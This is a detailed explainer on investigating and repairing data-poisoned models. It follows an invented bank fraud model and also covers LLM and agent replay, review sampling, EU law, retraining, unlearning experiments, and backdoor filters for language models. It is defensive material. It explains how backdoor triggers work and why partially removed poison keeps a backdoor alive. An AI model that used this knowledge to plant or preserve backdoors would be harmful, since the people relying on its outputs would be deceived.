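The proof fails if one of the supposedly clean months contains poison, so the bank should use the outer window. That makes the six classifiers from March to August suspect and leaves only six clean ones. The six suspect classifiers could force a tie even if all the clean ones agree, so the bank could prove a result only if the clean vote is unanimous and the tie rule favours that result.

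Wang and Feizi note that the guarantee also applies to data that has already been poisoned, so investigators can use it after an attack. But it covers only the result of the vote, and the bank made its decisions with a single model. If the bank had used voting from the start, it could prove that many past outputs were unaffected. Voting now only provides a second result for comparison, one that the suspect months could not have changed. If that result matches the logged decision, there is good reason to set the payment aside, but the match doesn't prove that a clean version of the bank's own model would have decided the same way.

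Wang and Feizi tested the method by classifying 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. They predicted the categories of each month's headlines using only data from earlier months. With 24 one-month classifiers, they could guarantee a sizable share of the correct predictions against attacks that began as early as 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, or against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

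A single classifier trained on the latest month was right only 54.09% of the time, even without an attack, so a guaranteed answer can still be wrong. Training on 12 months lowered accuracy slightly, to 53.15%, because the news changes quickly. With the longer period, accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 52% to 62% on travel. A bank that trains on single months would keep up with new kinds of fraud, but each classifier would be trained on few examples of any one kind.

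### What changes for language models

A language model usually chooses each token at random from a set of likely ones, so a single difference between the deployed model's answer and the clean model's is weak evidence of poisoning. Investigators have to send each request to both models many times and compare how often a certain kind of answer appears. Suppose the deployed model recommends an insecure setting in 40 of 100 runs and the clean model does so in 10. Poisoning would then account for about 30 of the 40 bad answers, but investigators couldn't tell whether a particular answer in the log was one of those it caused.

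Turning off the random choice ("temperature 0") makes the software always take the most probable token, but hosted services can still give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them. A tiny difference can change one token, and with it the rest of the answer. In the lab's test on a model with 235 billion parameters, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*.

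Investigators can make their replay repeatable by using software that gives the same result at any batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 32-bit arithmetic also removes most of the variation. Neither step recreates the server conditions that produced a logged answer, so even the original model may not reproduce that answer exactly.

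A clean reference model is also harder to get. If the poison came in through fine-tuning, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect examples. If it came in earlier, training a new model from scratch may cost too much. An older checkpoint can stand in for the clean model, but it lacks everything else the model has learned since.

Agents are even harder to replay. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a small difference in wording can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information and changes every later step. Even with a fixed random seed, a web page or database may have changed since the original run. To repeat a run, investigators need the output of every tool and the full text that the model received at each step, including retrieved documents, stored memories and the list of available tools.

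A replayed agent shouldn't have access to live tools, because it might send an email or pay a refund a second time. It can use the recorded tool outputs instead, but only until it takes an action that the original agent didn't take, which has no recorded output. Investigators can avoid this problem by testing one step at a time, giving the clean model the recorded text from each step and checking what it would do next. The poisoning may have changed the run at the first step where the clean model consistently chooses a different action. Investigators should treat everything the original agent did after that step as suspect, even if the later actions look reasonable.

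Many services delete conversations after a short time or never store them, and without the inputs the operator can't search or replay them. The operator may still know which customers used the poisoned version, and it can estimate how often affected outputs occurred from the conversations it kept. That estimate may be too low if the customers who refused logging are the ones an attacker would most want to reach. The operator should list the missing outputs as unknown, not unaffected.

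When the text does exist, investigators have to decide which changed answers mattered, and they should write down what counts as an important difference before they compare anything. This might be a new security flaw in code or a different refund decision by a customer-service agent. The amount of changed text is a poor guide, because a fully reworded answer can give the same advice while one changed digit can send money to the wrong account. Another language model can sort the pairs of answers, provided it isn't derived from the suspect model, and people can then check a sample large enough to catch rare errors.

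The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. They should also receive some pairs in which both answers came from the clean model. If they find important differences in 5% of those pairs, then finding them in 6% of the pairs that compare the deployed model with the clean one is weak evidence that the poisoning changed anything.

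## Reviewing, correcting and reporting affected decisions

The bank's replay through clean models produced different decisions on 72,000 payments. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 6,000 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one analyst. Some cardholders may not have noticed the fraud yet, and card networks limit how long a bank has to dispute a payment. The order of review therefore affects how much money the bank can recover.

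### Which decisions to review first

A payment belongs near the front of the queue if the poisoning probably changed the decision, the decision did serious harm, and the bank can still do something about it. A rough score combines the three:

priority(x) = q(x) × h(x) × r(x)

Here q(x) is the share of clean models that would have produced a different decision, h(x) is the amount lost, and r(x) is the share of that loss that a correction could still prevent or repair. A fraud of €800 with q = 0.9 scores 720 if the bank can recover all of it. A fraud of €5,000 with q = 0.9 scores zero if the bank has already refunded the cardholder and can no longer dispute the payment. The bank should still review that payment eventually, because it may be in the training data with a false label.

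Other organisations can't express harm in euros so easily. If a poisoned model missed tumours in some scans and raised false alarms in others, a hospital should usually start with the recent misses, because treatment may still help those patients, while the hospital can't undo a biopsy that followed a false alarm.

In the invented case, 1,900 of the payments scored by the six suspect models have the rare value, and 1,240 of these get a different decision from the clean model. The bank reviews those 1,240 first. At the average rate of chance disagreement (0.45%), only about nine of the 1,900 decisions would differ, so the poisoning probably explains nearly all of the 1,240 differences. Some of those 1,240 payments may still be honest.

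The bank can't stop there. It estimated that the poisoning changed about 18,000 outputs, and 1,240 is only 7% of that. The others may come from a second trigger or from side effects of the poisoning, or the estimate may be too high. If the whole excess lies in the attacker's direction, as the bank assumed earlier, the queue looks like this:

| Order | Payments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare value present, and the decision changes | 1,240 |
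| 2 | No rare value; the deployed model passed the payment and the clean model flags it | About 43,800 |
| 3 | The deployed model flagged the payment and the clean model passes it | About 27,000 |
| 4 | A random sample of payments on which both models agree | Drawn from 11,928,000 |

Within each group, the bank sorts by the priority score. At the start, it should also check a few hundred randomly chosen payments from the second and third groups. If wrongly blocked customers suffered more than expected, for example because the bank also froze their cards, the third group should be reviewed sooner.

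### Checking the decisions nobody flagged

Some of the 11,928,000 payments on which the models agree could still be affected. The clean model may have passed a particular fraud by chance, or it may contain undetected poison. The bank can't review all of these payments, but it can review a random sample and calculate how many of the rest might be affected.

Suppose a share p of these payments is affected. The chance that n random payments include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

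(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the bank reviews 3,000 random payments and finds no affected cases, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For 11,928,000 payments, that is about 11,900, nearly ten times the number in the first group. To bring the limit down to 100 payments, the bank would need to review about 358,000 payments and find no affected cases. That is five times the number on the whole flagged list.

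If the sample contains one affected case, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n. With 3,000 reviews, the limit is 18,900 affected payments and the best estimate is about 4,000. The bank should then check what the affected payment has in common with others and search for more like it, because it may be the first sign of a second trigger.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every affected case. Reviewers can't tell from a payment how a clean model would have scored it, but they can establish whether the decision was wrong, usually by asking the cardholder. The bank then runs the wrongly decided payments through several more clean models to see whether poisoning is a likely cause. This misses affected decisions that happened to be right, but those need no correction. If reviewers also overlook one in five of the harmful cases, the limit rises from 11,900 to about 14,900.

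A bank learns little from a simple random sample about small groups in which an error would be costly. Suppose 60,000 of the unflagged payments are for more than €1,000. A sample of 3,000 would include only about 15 of them. In stratified sampling, the bank divides the payments into groups and samples each one separately. It could review 1,000 of the large payments and 2,000 of the others. If it finds no affected case in either sample, the limits are 0.3% of the large payments, or 180, and 0.15% of the rest, or about 17,800. The limit for the large payments is much tighter than a simple random sample of 3,000 would give, but the limit for the others is looser.

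The 660 payments that have the rare value but get the same decision from both models should form a stratum of their own, and the bank should review every one. If the clean model still has some of the backdoor, the missed frauds will probably be among them.

Because the strata are sampled at different rates, the bank has to weight the results. If it finds five affected cases among the 1,000 large payments sampled and none among the 2,000 others, it estimates that 0.5% of the 60,000 large payments, or 300, were affected. Treating the two samples as one would give an estimate of 5/3,000 of all 11,928,000 payments, or nearly 20,000.

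### Why reviewers shouldn't know the group

An analyst who knows that a payment came from the list of 1,240 expects fraud and may accept weak evidence of it, but may hurry through a payment from the random sample. The bank would then find too many errors on the list and too few in the sample, which would make its search look more successful than it was.

To avoid this, the bank mixes payments from all the groups into one queue and hides the model's score and the reason for selection. It also has to hide the field with the rare value, unless an analyst needs it to judge the payment. Urgent cases can still come first if the bank mixes some ordinary payments in with them. The queue should also include payments whose true outcome the bank already knows. If reviewers correctly identify 80 of 100 known frauds, the bank can estimate that they miss about one in five elsewhere. A second analyst can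 repeat some reviews, and frequent disagreement would suggest that the instructions are unclear.

### Correcting a decision

The clean model can also be wrong, so the bank needs evidence from outside both models, such as what the cardholder says about the payment. If the payment was fraudulent, the bank refunds the cardholder, replaces the card, disputes the payment if it still can, and changes the label in its data. If the bank blocked an honest payment, it removes any fraud marker from the customer's file and tells anyone it shared the marker with about the removal.

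The bank should record each correction next to the original decision and not overwrite it. Investigators may need the original later, for example if they find a second trigger and have to repeat the search.

### Following the damage onward

Correcting a payment doesn't correct everything that depended on it, so the bank has to find what used each affected output, then what used those results, and so on until it finds nothing new.

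The backdoor's errors are most likely to reach a retrained model through the training labels, since the bank labels unreported payments "legitimate", including any frauds that the backdoor let through. Removing the supplier's records doesn't remove these labels, because the payments never came from the supplier. The bank needs a record of where each label came from. It can keep a label that a cardholder confirmed, or that an analyst assigned without seeing the model's score. It can't discard every label based only on the lack of a report, since nearly all honest payments are labelled that way, but it can keep the 72,000 listed payments out of training until someone has checked them. It should make the same changes in any other dataset that contains copies of the labels.

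Models distilled or fine-tuned from the poisoned one may also have the backdoor. In distillation, a developer trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the first one's outputs. The second model can learn the backdoor if its training inputs include the trigger, and a large set of real payments will probably include some with the rare value. A fine-tuned copy starts from the poisoned parameters, and experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that more training often fails to remove the backdoor.

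The bank can find these models by searching its records for training runs that started from a suspect checkpoint or used its outputs as training data. Comparing file hashes will find exact copies that nobody documented, but not fine-tuned ones. The bank then runs the rare-value test on each model it finds. It has to repair any model that fails or rebuild it from a clean parent. A model that passes could still have a backdoor with a different trigger, so the bank may want to rebuild it too if its errors could do serious harm. A developer that has released a poisoned model also has to warn everyone who downloaded it.

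Decisions made by people are the hardest to trace because those people may not have recorded that they relied on the model. An analyst may have closed an investigation after seeing a low fraud score, or a manager may have relaxed the checks on a merchant whose fraud figures looked good. Access logs show who opened which scores, and the bank can ask those people which decisions followed. Someone else should then make each decision again without seeing the score or the original decision. If a decision was based on monthly totals, the bank recalculates them before the decision is made again.

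### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, corrections and incident reports, but most of them cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the exception applies when fraud detection is the system's main intended use. The bank's fraud model is therefore exempt from these high-risk rules, but they would cover a credit-scoring model that learned from the same poisoned records. The entry for pricing life and health insurance has no exception for fraud detection.

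The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model is both. The European Commission's website gives the current wording of *Article 12*, *Article 20*, *Article 26* and *Article 73*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 19. After a poisoning, their main duties are:

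| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 20 | Provider | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and tell deployers; if the system presents a risk, also investigate and tell the authorities |
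| 26 | Deployer | Suspend a system that may present a risk and report it to the provider and the authorities; keep logs for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days |

Articles 12, 19, 20 and 26 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a system already in service is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A major repair after a poisoning could therefore bring an older system under the Act.

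Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the amendment did not postpone it. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether any provider has to report before then.

The 15 days start when the provider or deployer learns of the serious incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limit is 10 days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An audit like the bank's could easily take longer than any of these limits, but Article 73 lets the provider submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

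Deployers have less time. They must inform the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This could conflict with its duty to correct the fault immediately. Disabling the system and testing repairs on a copy should satisfy both requirements, whereas patching the only copy might destroy the evidence.

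Banks have a narrower duty to report under the AI Act. Where a provider's sector already has equivalent reporting rules, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law in Annex III systems. Taylor Wessing lists financial services among these sectors because of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. DORA's own rules for reporting major technology incidents could apply to the poisoned fraud model even though it isn't high-risk.

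Medical devices follow a similar pattern. If a poisoned scan-reading model misses a tumour and the patient is harmed, the manufacturer reports the case under medical-device law. Under the AI Act, it reports only breaches of fundamental-rights law, to an authority that each country chooses. The logging and correction duties for such devices could still change, because the European Union has told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where equally strict product law can limit those duties.

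The AI Act leaves data-protection law in place, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where it allows such decisions, people can generally ask for a human review and contest the result. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. One blocked card payment may be too minor to qualify, but a refused loan or a frozen account could well qualify. People also have the right to get inaccurate personal data corrected, such as a false fraud marker, and the company generally has to pass the correction on to those who received the data.

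### When six months of logs is too short

The six-month minimum doesn't apply to the fraud model, but a bank might adopt it for all its systems. The outer window in the invented case runs for seven months, from 1 March to 30 September. On 30 September, logs kept for exactly six months would go back only to 30 March, so the access log for 20 March, when the first confirmed poisoned example arrived, would be gone. Even if the minimum applied, Articles 19 and 26 might not have required the bank to keep that log, because they cover logs that the AI system itself generates, and another program may record the arrival of data.

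The suspect models began scoring payments on 1 April, so the bank would start deleting records of their decisions the day after the discovery. If it waited until the end of October to suspend deletion, it would lose the records of nearly all of the April model's 2 million decisions. If the poison had entered in September 2025, the logs would cover only six of the 12 suspect models.

Financial institutions must keep the logs of their high-risk systems under financial-services law, which may require a longer period. The bank would need 13 months of logs to check every decision that a record could have influenced. A record that arrives on 1 March goes into 12 monthly models, and the last of them stays in service until the end of the following March.

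Data-protection law, however, bars a company from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The bank should document why it needs the longer period, replace names and card numbers with codes, and restrict access, but it must still keep every input that a replay needs. Article 12 doesn't settle which data to keep, because it describes what most logs must make possible without listing full inputs or model versions.

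A written retention policy doesn't guarantee that the logs exist. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often can't prove that their policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The bank can check its own logs by choosing an old payment at random, retrieving the full input and model version, and trying to reproduce the score.

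## Retraining: what to remove and where to restart

The bank can't run the October retraining as planned, because the training data would still include the poison. It has to decide which records to leave out and where to restart training. If it leaves out too few, the new model may learn the backdoor again. If it starts from a model that has already learned from the poison, the backdoor may survive even if the new data is clean, since further training often fails to remove a backdoor.

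### Which records to leave out

The October model would train on 12 million records from October 2025 to September 2026. In the invented case, the bank can delete individual records, everything that came from one source in the outer window, or everything that arrived in that window.

| What the bank removes | Records | Share of training data | Poison it could miss | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
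| The poisoned examples found | 550 | 0.005% | The 50 or so still missing, perhaps many more, and any for a second trigger | Almost nothing |
| The supplier's records from the outer window | 560,000 | 4.7% | Poison that came by another route or before 1 March | Recent payments of kinds that only the supplier covers |
| All records from March to September | 7 million | 58% | Poison from before 1 March | Every kind of fraud that first appeared in those seven months |

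Deleting by source is useful because the bank doesn't need to know which of the supplier's records are poisoned, or what the trigger is. The loss of accuracy is hard to predict. The model may hardly change if other suppliers cover similar payments, but if this supplier is the only source for one country, the model would have no examples from that country newer than February.

The bank can measure this loss without using suspect data. Its 1 March snapshot holds records from March 2025 to February 2026. The bank trains one model on all of them and another without the supplier's last seven months, then compares the two on later payments whose outcomes cardholders have confirmed. It should look separately at the kinds of payment the supplier covers, because an average over all payments could hide a serious gap.

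Deleting the whole period would leave only 5 million records, from October to February. Adding the snapshot's older records would bring the total back to 12 million, but the bank would then be training on the same data as its March model and might as well restore that model. Deleting a whole period therefore makes sense mainly when the poison could have come by any route and no trustworthy model from before the window survives.

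If the bank chooses either of the two smaller deletions, it also has to keep the unchecked payments on its review list out of training, since some may be mislabelled frauds.

### Why removing most of the poison may not be enough

The case for deleting only the 550 known examples is that it barely reduces accuracy and the bank believes it has found about 92% of the poison. The main evidence against it comes from *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), which examines what happens when a developer deletes the altered examples it has found and retrains from scratch on the rest.

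The researchers trained a ResNet-9 neural network on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-100, both collections of small photographs. To create a backdoor, they added a white patch to 1% of the training images and gave all of these the same label. In a separate test, they swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the altered images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

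Retraining did nothing against the backdoor when less than 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. Only 500 images were poisoned, so 100 remained at 80%, and the results were still poor. The trend was similar when Goel and colleagues poisoned 0.2% or 2% of the data. When they swapped labels instead, accuracy on the two confused classes rose steadily as they removed more of the altered images.

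They repeated the backdoor test on PCam, a set of lymph-node scans that a model classifies as showing cancer or not. Retraining again performed poorly until they removed most of the poison. This test is closer to the bank's situation, since a fraud model also chooses between two classes.

The experiments were easier than a real investigation in one respect. Goel and colleagues removed a random sample of the altered images, so the ones they left were no different from the ones they removed. Real investigators tend to find the conspicuous examples first, and the ones they miss may have something in common.

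The few remaining backdoor examples have such a large effect because they all link the same trigger to the same label. A model can learn that link from a handful of examples and apply it to any input with the trigger, and clean data rarely contain the trigger to contradict it. Random labelling errors have no common pattern, so an error left in the data does little harm beyond the example itself. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains this difference in terms of regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples resemble one another.

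Schoepf and colleagues tested retraining with 1,000 corrupted images, varying the fraction of them that had been identified across ten levels. They used random label errors, swapped classes and a backdoor. As the identified fraction fell, retraining failed more suddenly when the corruption was more regular. This result fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

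### What later tests add

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed replication in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They poisoned 450 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with each of three triggers and trained a larger network, ResNet-18, with five random seeds. The table gives the attack success rate after they removed part of the poison and retrained from scratch.

| Trigger | Original model | 10% of poison removed | 25% removed | All removed |
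|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Slight warping of the image | 77.1% | 76.1% | 70.2% | 1.3% |

They then used the 45 poisoned images they treated as known to search for the other 405. They looked for the features that distinguished the known images inside the model, and flagged other images in which the same features were strong. One version of the search, with a cut-off based on the known images, found about 90% of the rest for every trigger. After retraining without these images, the attack success rate was 1.3% for the patch and 3.0% for the warp. For the noise it still averaged 88.6%, although only about 45 poisoned images remained, or 0.1% of the training data.

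Another version flagged a fixed 675 images. It caught all the noise examples and cut that attack's success rate to 0.2%, but it missed about a third of the warped examples, which left that attack's success rate at 17.1%. It also relied on the investigators knowing roughly how much poison there was.

These results don't support a general threshold of 80%, although Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, still describe it as the level below which existing methods quickly get worse. With the noise trigger, removing 90% of the poison was too little, while the clean-label attack in *Δ-Influence* stopped working after the right 19% was removed. The outcome depends on how many poisoned examples remain and how strongly each one teaches the behaviour.

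The bank therefore can't rely on its estimate of 92%, which is probably optimistic. Its own history is better evidence than a percentage from image experiments. The April model's training data included the poisoned examples that arrived in March, yet the model passed only 3% of the altered frauds. If at least 50 of the confirmed examples arrived that month, another 50 of the same strength would probably be too few to plant the backdoor. The bank can also retrain without the 550 and repeat the rare-value test. Neither check rules out a second trigger, and the examples that both searches missed may work differently from those they found.

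Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give some reassurance about deleting too much. In the search for warped images, the first version flagged 2,060 images, more than four in five of which had not been poisoned. That was 4.6% of the training data, almost the same share as the supplier's suspect records. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. However, each class of image still had thousands of other examples, which may not be true of payments that only one supplier records.

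On this evidence, the bank should start by leaving out all 560,000 records and make exceptions only if the measured loss is serious. It could then readmit records for the payments that need them most, after checking each label against an outside source. Correct labels can't rule out clean-label poison, so every readmitted record brings back some risk.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

If a developer has a checkpoint from before the outer window, it may not need to repeat all of training. It can restore the checkpoint and replay the later steps without the suspect data. If the full run has N steps and the checkpoint dates from step s, the replay takes about (N − s)/N of the compute of a full run. A checkpoint from 70% of the way through therefore saves about 70% of the compute, but a very early one saves little.

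Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the poison arrived works only if the model was trained on its data in roughly the order it arrived. Most training programs shuffle the records first. If 600 poisoned examples are scattered at random among 12 million, the first appears after about 20,000 records on average, so nearly every checkpoint from that run has already been trained on some of them.

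A bank that starts each monthly model from random parameters gains nothing from a mid-run checkpoint. It has to retrain in full, but it does that every month anyway. If the bank updates the previous month's model instead, the poison may have passed from each model to the next. The bank would have to go back to the March model and replay the seven monthly updates from April to October.

Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered, rather than from scratch, can make a repair affordable for the developer of a large language model. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the developer only has to return to the model as it was before fine-tuning. If it entered early in the main training run, the developer may have to repeat almost all of that run.

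When Haider and colleagues repaired their charger and solar controllers this way, they replayed only 50 rounds of training, compared with 3,000 for full retraining. The replay took two seconds for the charger. It cut the share of test outputs that broke a physical limit from 34.2% to 2.8%, compared with 0.9% after full retraining. The restored model had completed only 950 rounds in all, which may explain the difference.

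They also warn that attacks on such systems often come to light weeks or months later. By then, routine clean-up may have deleted the checkpoint, or the attacker may have altered it. The bank's outer window opened seven months before the discovery, so a company that kept only its last three monthly models would have had no clean model to restore.

To resume training exactly, a checkpoint needs the parameters, the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the parameters), the settings and the state of the random number generator, according to *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, so a full checkpoint holds about three times as many numbers as the finished model. *LayerCheck* cites earlier work in which saving checkpoints took up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases.

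Their own system saves each layer of a model only after it has changed enough, which makes the checkpoints up to 22.6 times smaller in total. After a crash, it combines the newest saved copy of every layer. A developer recovering from poisoning instead needs the latest copy of each layer from before the outer window, so such a system must not discard older copies too soon.

### Retraining only part of the system

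*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) proposes another way to limit retraining. Its method, SISA, divides the training data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the checkpoint before that record's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there. With 20 equal shards, this takes at most a twentieth of the computation of a full run.

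Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA to handle people's requests that a company delete their data, which usually involve few records. But if the bank had spread its records at random over 20 shards, each shard would contain about 30 of the estimated 600 poisoned examples, and the bank would have to retrain the models for all 20.

Sharding helps after an attack only if the data is split along the routes by which poison might arrive. If the bank had given each supplier its own shard, it could suspend this supplier's model at once and retrain it on at most 8% of the data. If it had made one shard per month, the outer window would cover seven of the 12 shards for October. The drawback of either arrangement is that each model learns from fewer examples, and fraud is already rare.

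Haider and colleagues tested a version of sharding that averaged the parameters of four models, one per shard, instead of combining their outputs by vote. The attack reached only one shard. Repairing the charger model took 39 seconds, compared with two seconds for the checkpoint replay, and 3.9% of outputs across the two kinds of controller still broke a limit. Sharding also has to be set up before training, so it can't help with a model trained without it.

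For a few simple models, deletion is only a matter of subtraction. In ridge regression, the parameters W come from a formula:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B

G and B are sums with one term per training record, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the parameters small. To delete records, the developer subtracts their terms from both sums and solves the equation again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended this to a longer training process, and the result matched full retraining in all 2,400 tests. For a single model of this kind, subtraction was 52 to 70 times as fast as retraining, while SISA was 4 to 14 times as fast.

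Fast deletion does not remove undiscovered poison. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted only part of the poison from such a model, the backdoor survived exactly as it did after retraining.

### Recovering a jointly trained model

In federated learning, full retraining means asking every participant to take part again, and some may no longer be available. Cao and colleagues developed the first method that avoids most of this work, and *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every participant's update from each round. Once investigators have identified the malicious participants, the server rebuilds the model from the stored updates of the remaining participants.

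It can't simply add those updates together again, because each participant calculated its update for a shared model that the attacker had already influenced. The server has to estimate what the participant would have sent for the cleaner model:

new update ≈ old update + H · (new model − old model)

The server uses the stored history to approximate H, which describes how the participant's update changes as the shared model changes. The approximation errors build up over many rounds, so in the version by Li and colleagues, participants calculate exact updates at intervals and again at the end. Li and colleagues report that this produces a model comparable to a retrained one in much less time.

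With 100 participants, 1,000 rounds and a model of 1 million parameters, storing the updates alone takes about 400 gigabytes (100 billion numbers at four bytes each). A later method by Jiang and colleagues stores only selected information and rolls the model back part of the way. Stored updates can also reveal private data, so Li and colleagues split each update into coded shares that nobody can read without combining enough of them.

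A participant who passes on poisoned data may be as much a victim as the others. If the invented bank had trained its model jointly with other banks, removing all its updates would throw away the contribution of the 92% of its records that came from elsewhere. Cleaning its own data and calculating new updates would be better.

| Way of retraining | What the developer must have kept | What it has to repeat |
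|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Training data, code and settings | The whole run |
| From a checkpoint | A full checkpoint from before the outer window, and a log of the data used at each later step | Everything after the checkpoint |
| In shards | A model and checkpoints for each shard, and a list of which records went where | The affected shards |
| From federated updates | The shared model and each participant's update, for every round or a selection of rounds | A reconstruction, with some exact rounds |

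### Why waiting takes so long

The bank could also cut the supplier's feed, keep its monthly schedule and wait for the poisoned records to pass out of the 12-month training set. The latest confirmed poisoned record arrived on 30 June 2026, so the model of 1 July 2027 would be the first trained without any of the confirmed records. Until then, the bank would release nine more models trained on known poisoned records, and these would score 18 million payments.

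If the bank uses the outer window, it has to wait until 1 October 2027, and the backdoor may not fade steadily in the meantime. The attack success rate could stay high while most of the examples drop out, then fall quickly once too few remain.

The wait could go on forever, because frauds that the backdoor lets through add new false labels, each of which stays in the data for 12 months. Ageing out works only if the bank corrects or excludes those labels. It may not work at all for web data, because developers often add new pages to their collections without removing the old ones.

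### LAION-5B: contamination found after training

LAION-5B is the best-known case of a dataset withdrawn after models had learned from it, though no attack was involved. Released in 2022, it was a list of more than 5 billion image addresses with captions, collected automatically from the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION, the non-profit that made the list, took it offline.

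LAION chose to delete individual records. Working with child-protection organisations, it checked the list against their records of known illegal material and removed 2,236 links. It reissued the rest in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. Developers who held the old list could compare the two versions and remove the same links from their own copies. As with the bank's 550 records, this approach removes only material that somebody has already identified.

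The new list did not change models already trained on the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, remained available for months after the discovery. Thiel had recommended that developers withdraw models based on it unless they had added safeguards. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page, a site for sharing models, but other people had already downloaded it and kept distributing copies.

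## Patching the model without retraining

A patch is any repair short of retraining. The bank retrains every month, so it needs a patch mainly for the days or weeks until a clean model is ready. The operator of a large language model may depend on one for much longer, because a new training run costs too much or because another company trained the model and didn't share the data.

Filters intercept the model's inputs or outputs, while the other patches change its parameters. Which patches investigators can use depends largely on what they already know about the attack.

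| Patch | What it does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Stops or alters suspicious inputs | The trigger, or a way to recognise unusual inputs |
| Output filter | Compares the model's answers with another model's | A second model without the backdoor |
| Further training | Continues training on clean data | Clean data |
| Pruning | Removes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor | Clean data |
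| Gradient ascent | Reverses the training on poisoned examples | Known poisoned examples, and usually clean data |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Shrinks the parameters that matter most to poisoned examples | Some known poisoned examples and the training data |

Gradient ascent and dampening work only if the model's error changes smoothly with its parameters, as it does in a neural network. If the bank's fraud model is a set of decision trees, the bank will probably have to choose between a filter and retraining.

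### Filtering inputs and outputs

The bank already has an input filter, because it sends every payment with the rare value to manual review. In the invented case, 1,900 such payments came in over six months, or about ten a day. The filter takes little work to run and the bank can remove it at any time, but it won't stop a second trigger.

Some filters can be used without knowing the trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ONION, which looks for words that make a text unusually improbable. It should catch a random string of characters, but not a company name or a topic that people often write about. Other filters paraphrase the input to change a trigger's exact wording, which doesn't help if the trigger is the meaning of the request.

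An output filter called CleanGen runs a second language model alongside the suspect one. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen replaces that token with one generated by the second model. This works because a backdoored model assigns unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wanted.

Das and colleagues tested CleanGen and a fine-tuning method called CROW in more than 1,000 evaluations. Inputs with a trigger tend to cause abrupt changes between a model's layers, so CROW trains the model to process text more consistently from one layer to the next. The backdoors made models speak well or badly of a chosen topic, and the defender knew nothing about the trigger. The test was hard because the attacker had built the model and could poison as much of its training data as they liked. Both methods could weaken the backdoors, but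 they either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required a lot of extra computing.
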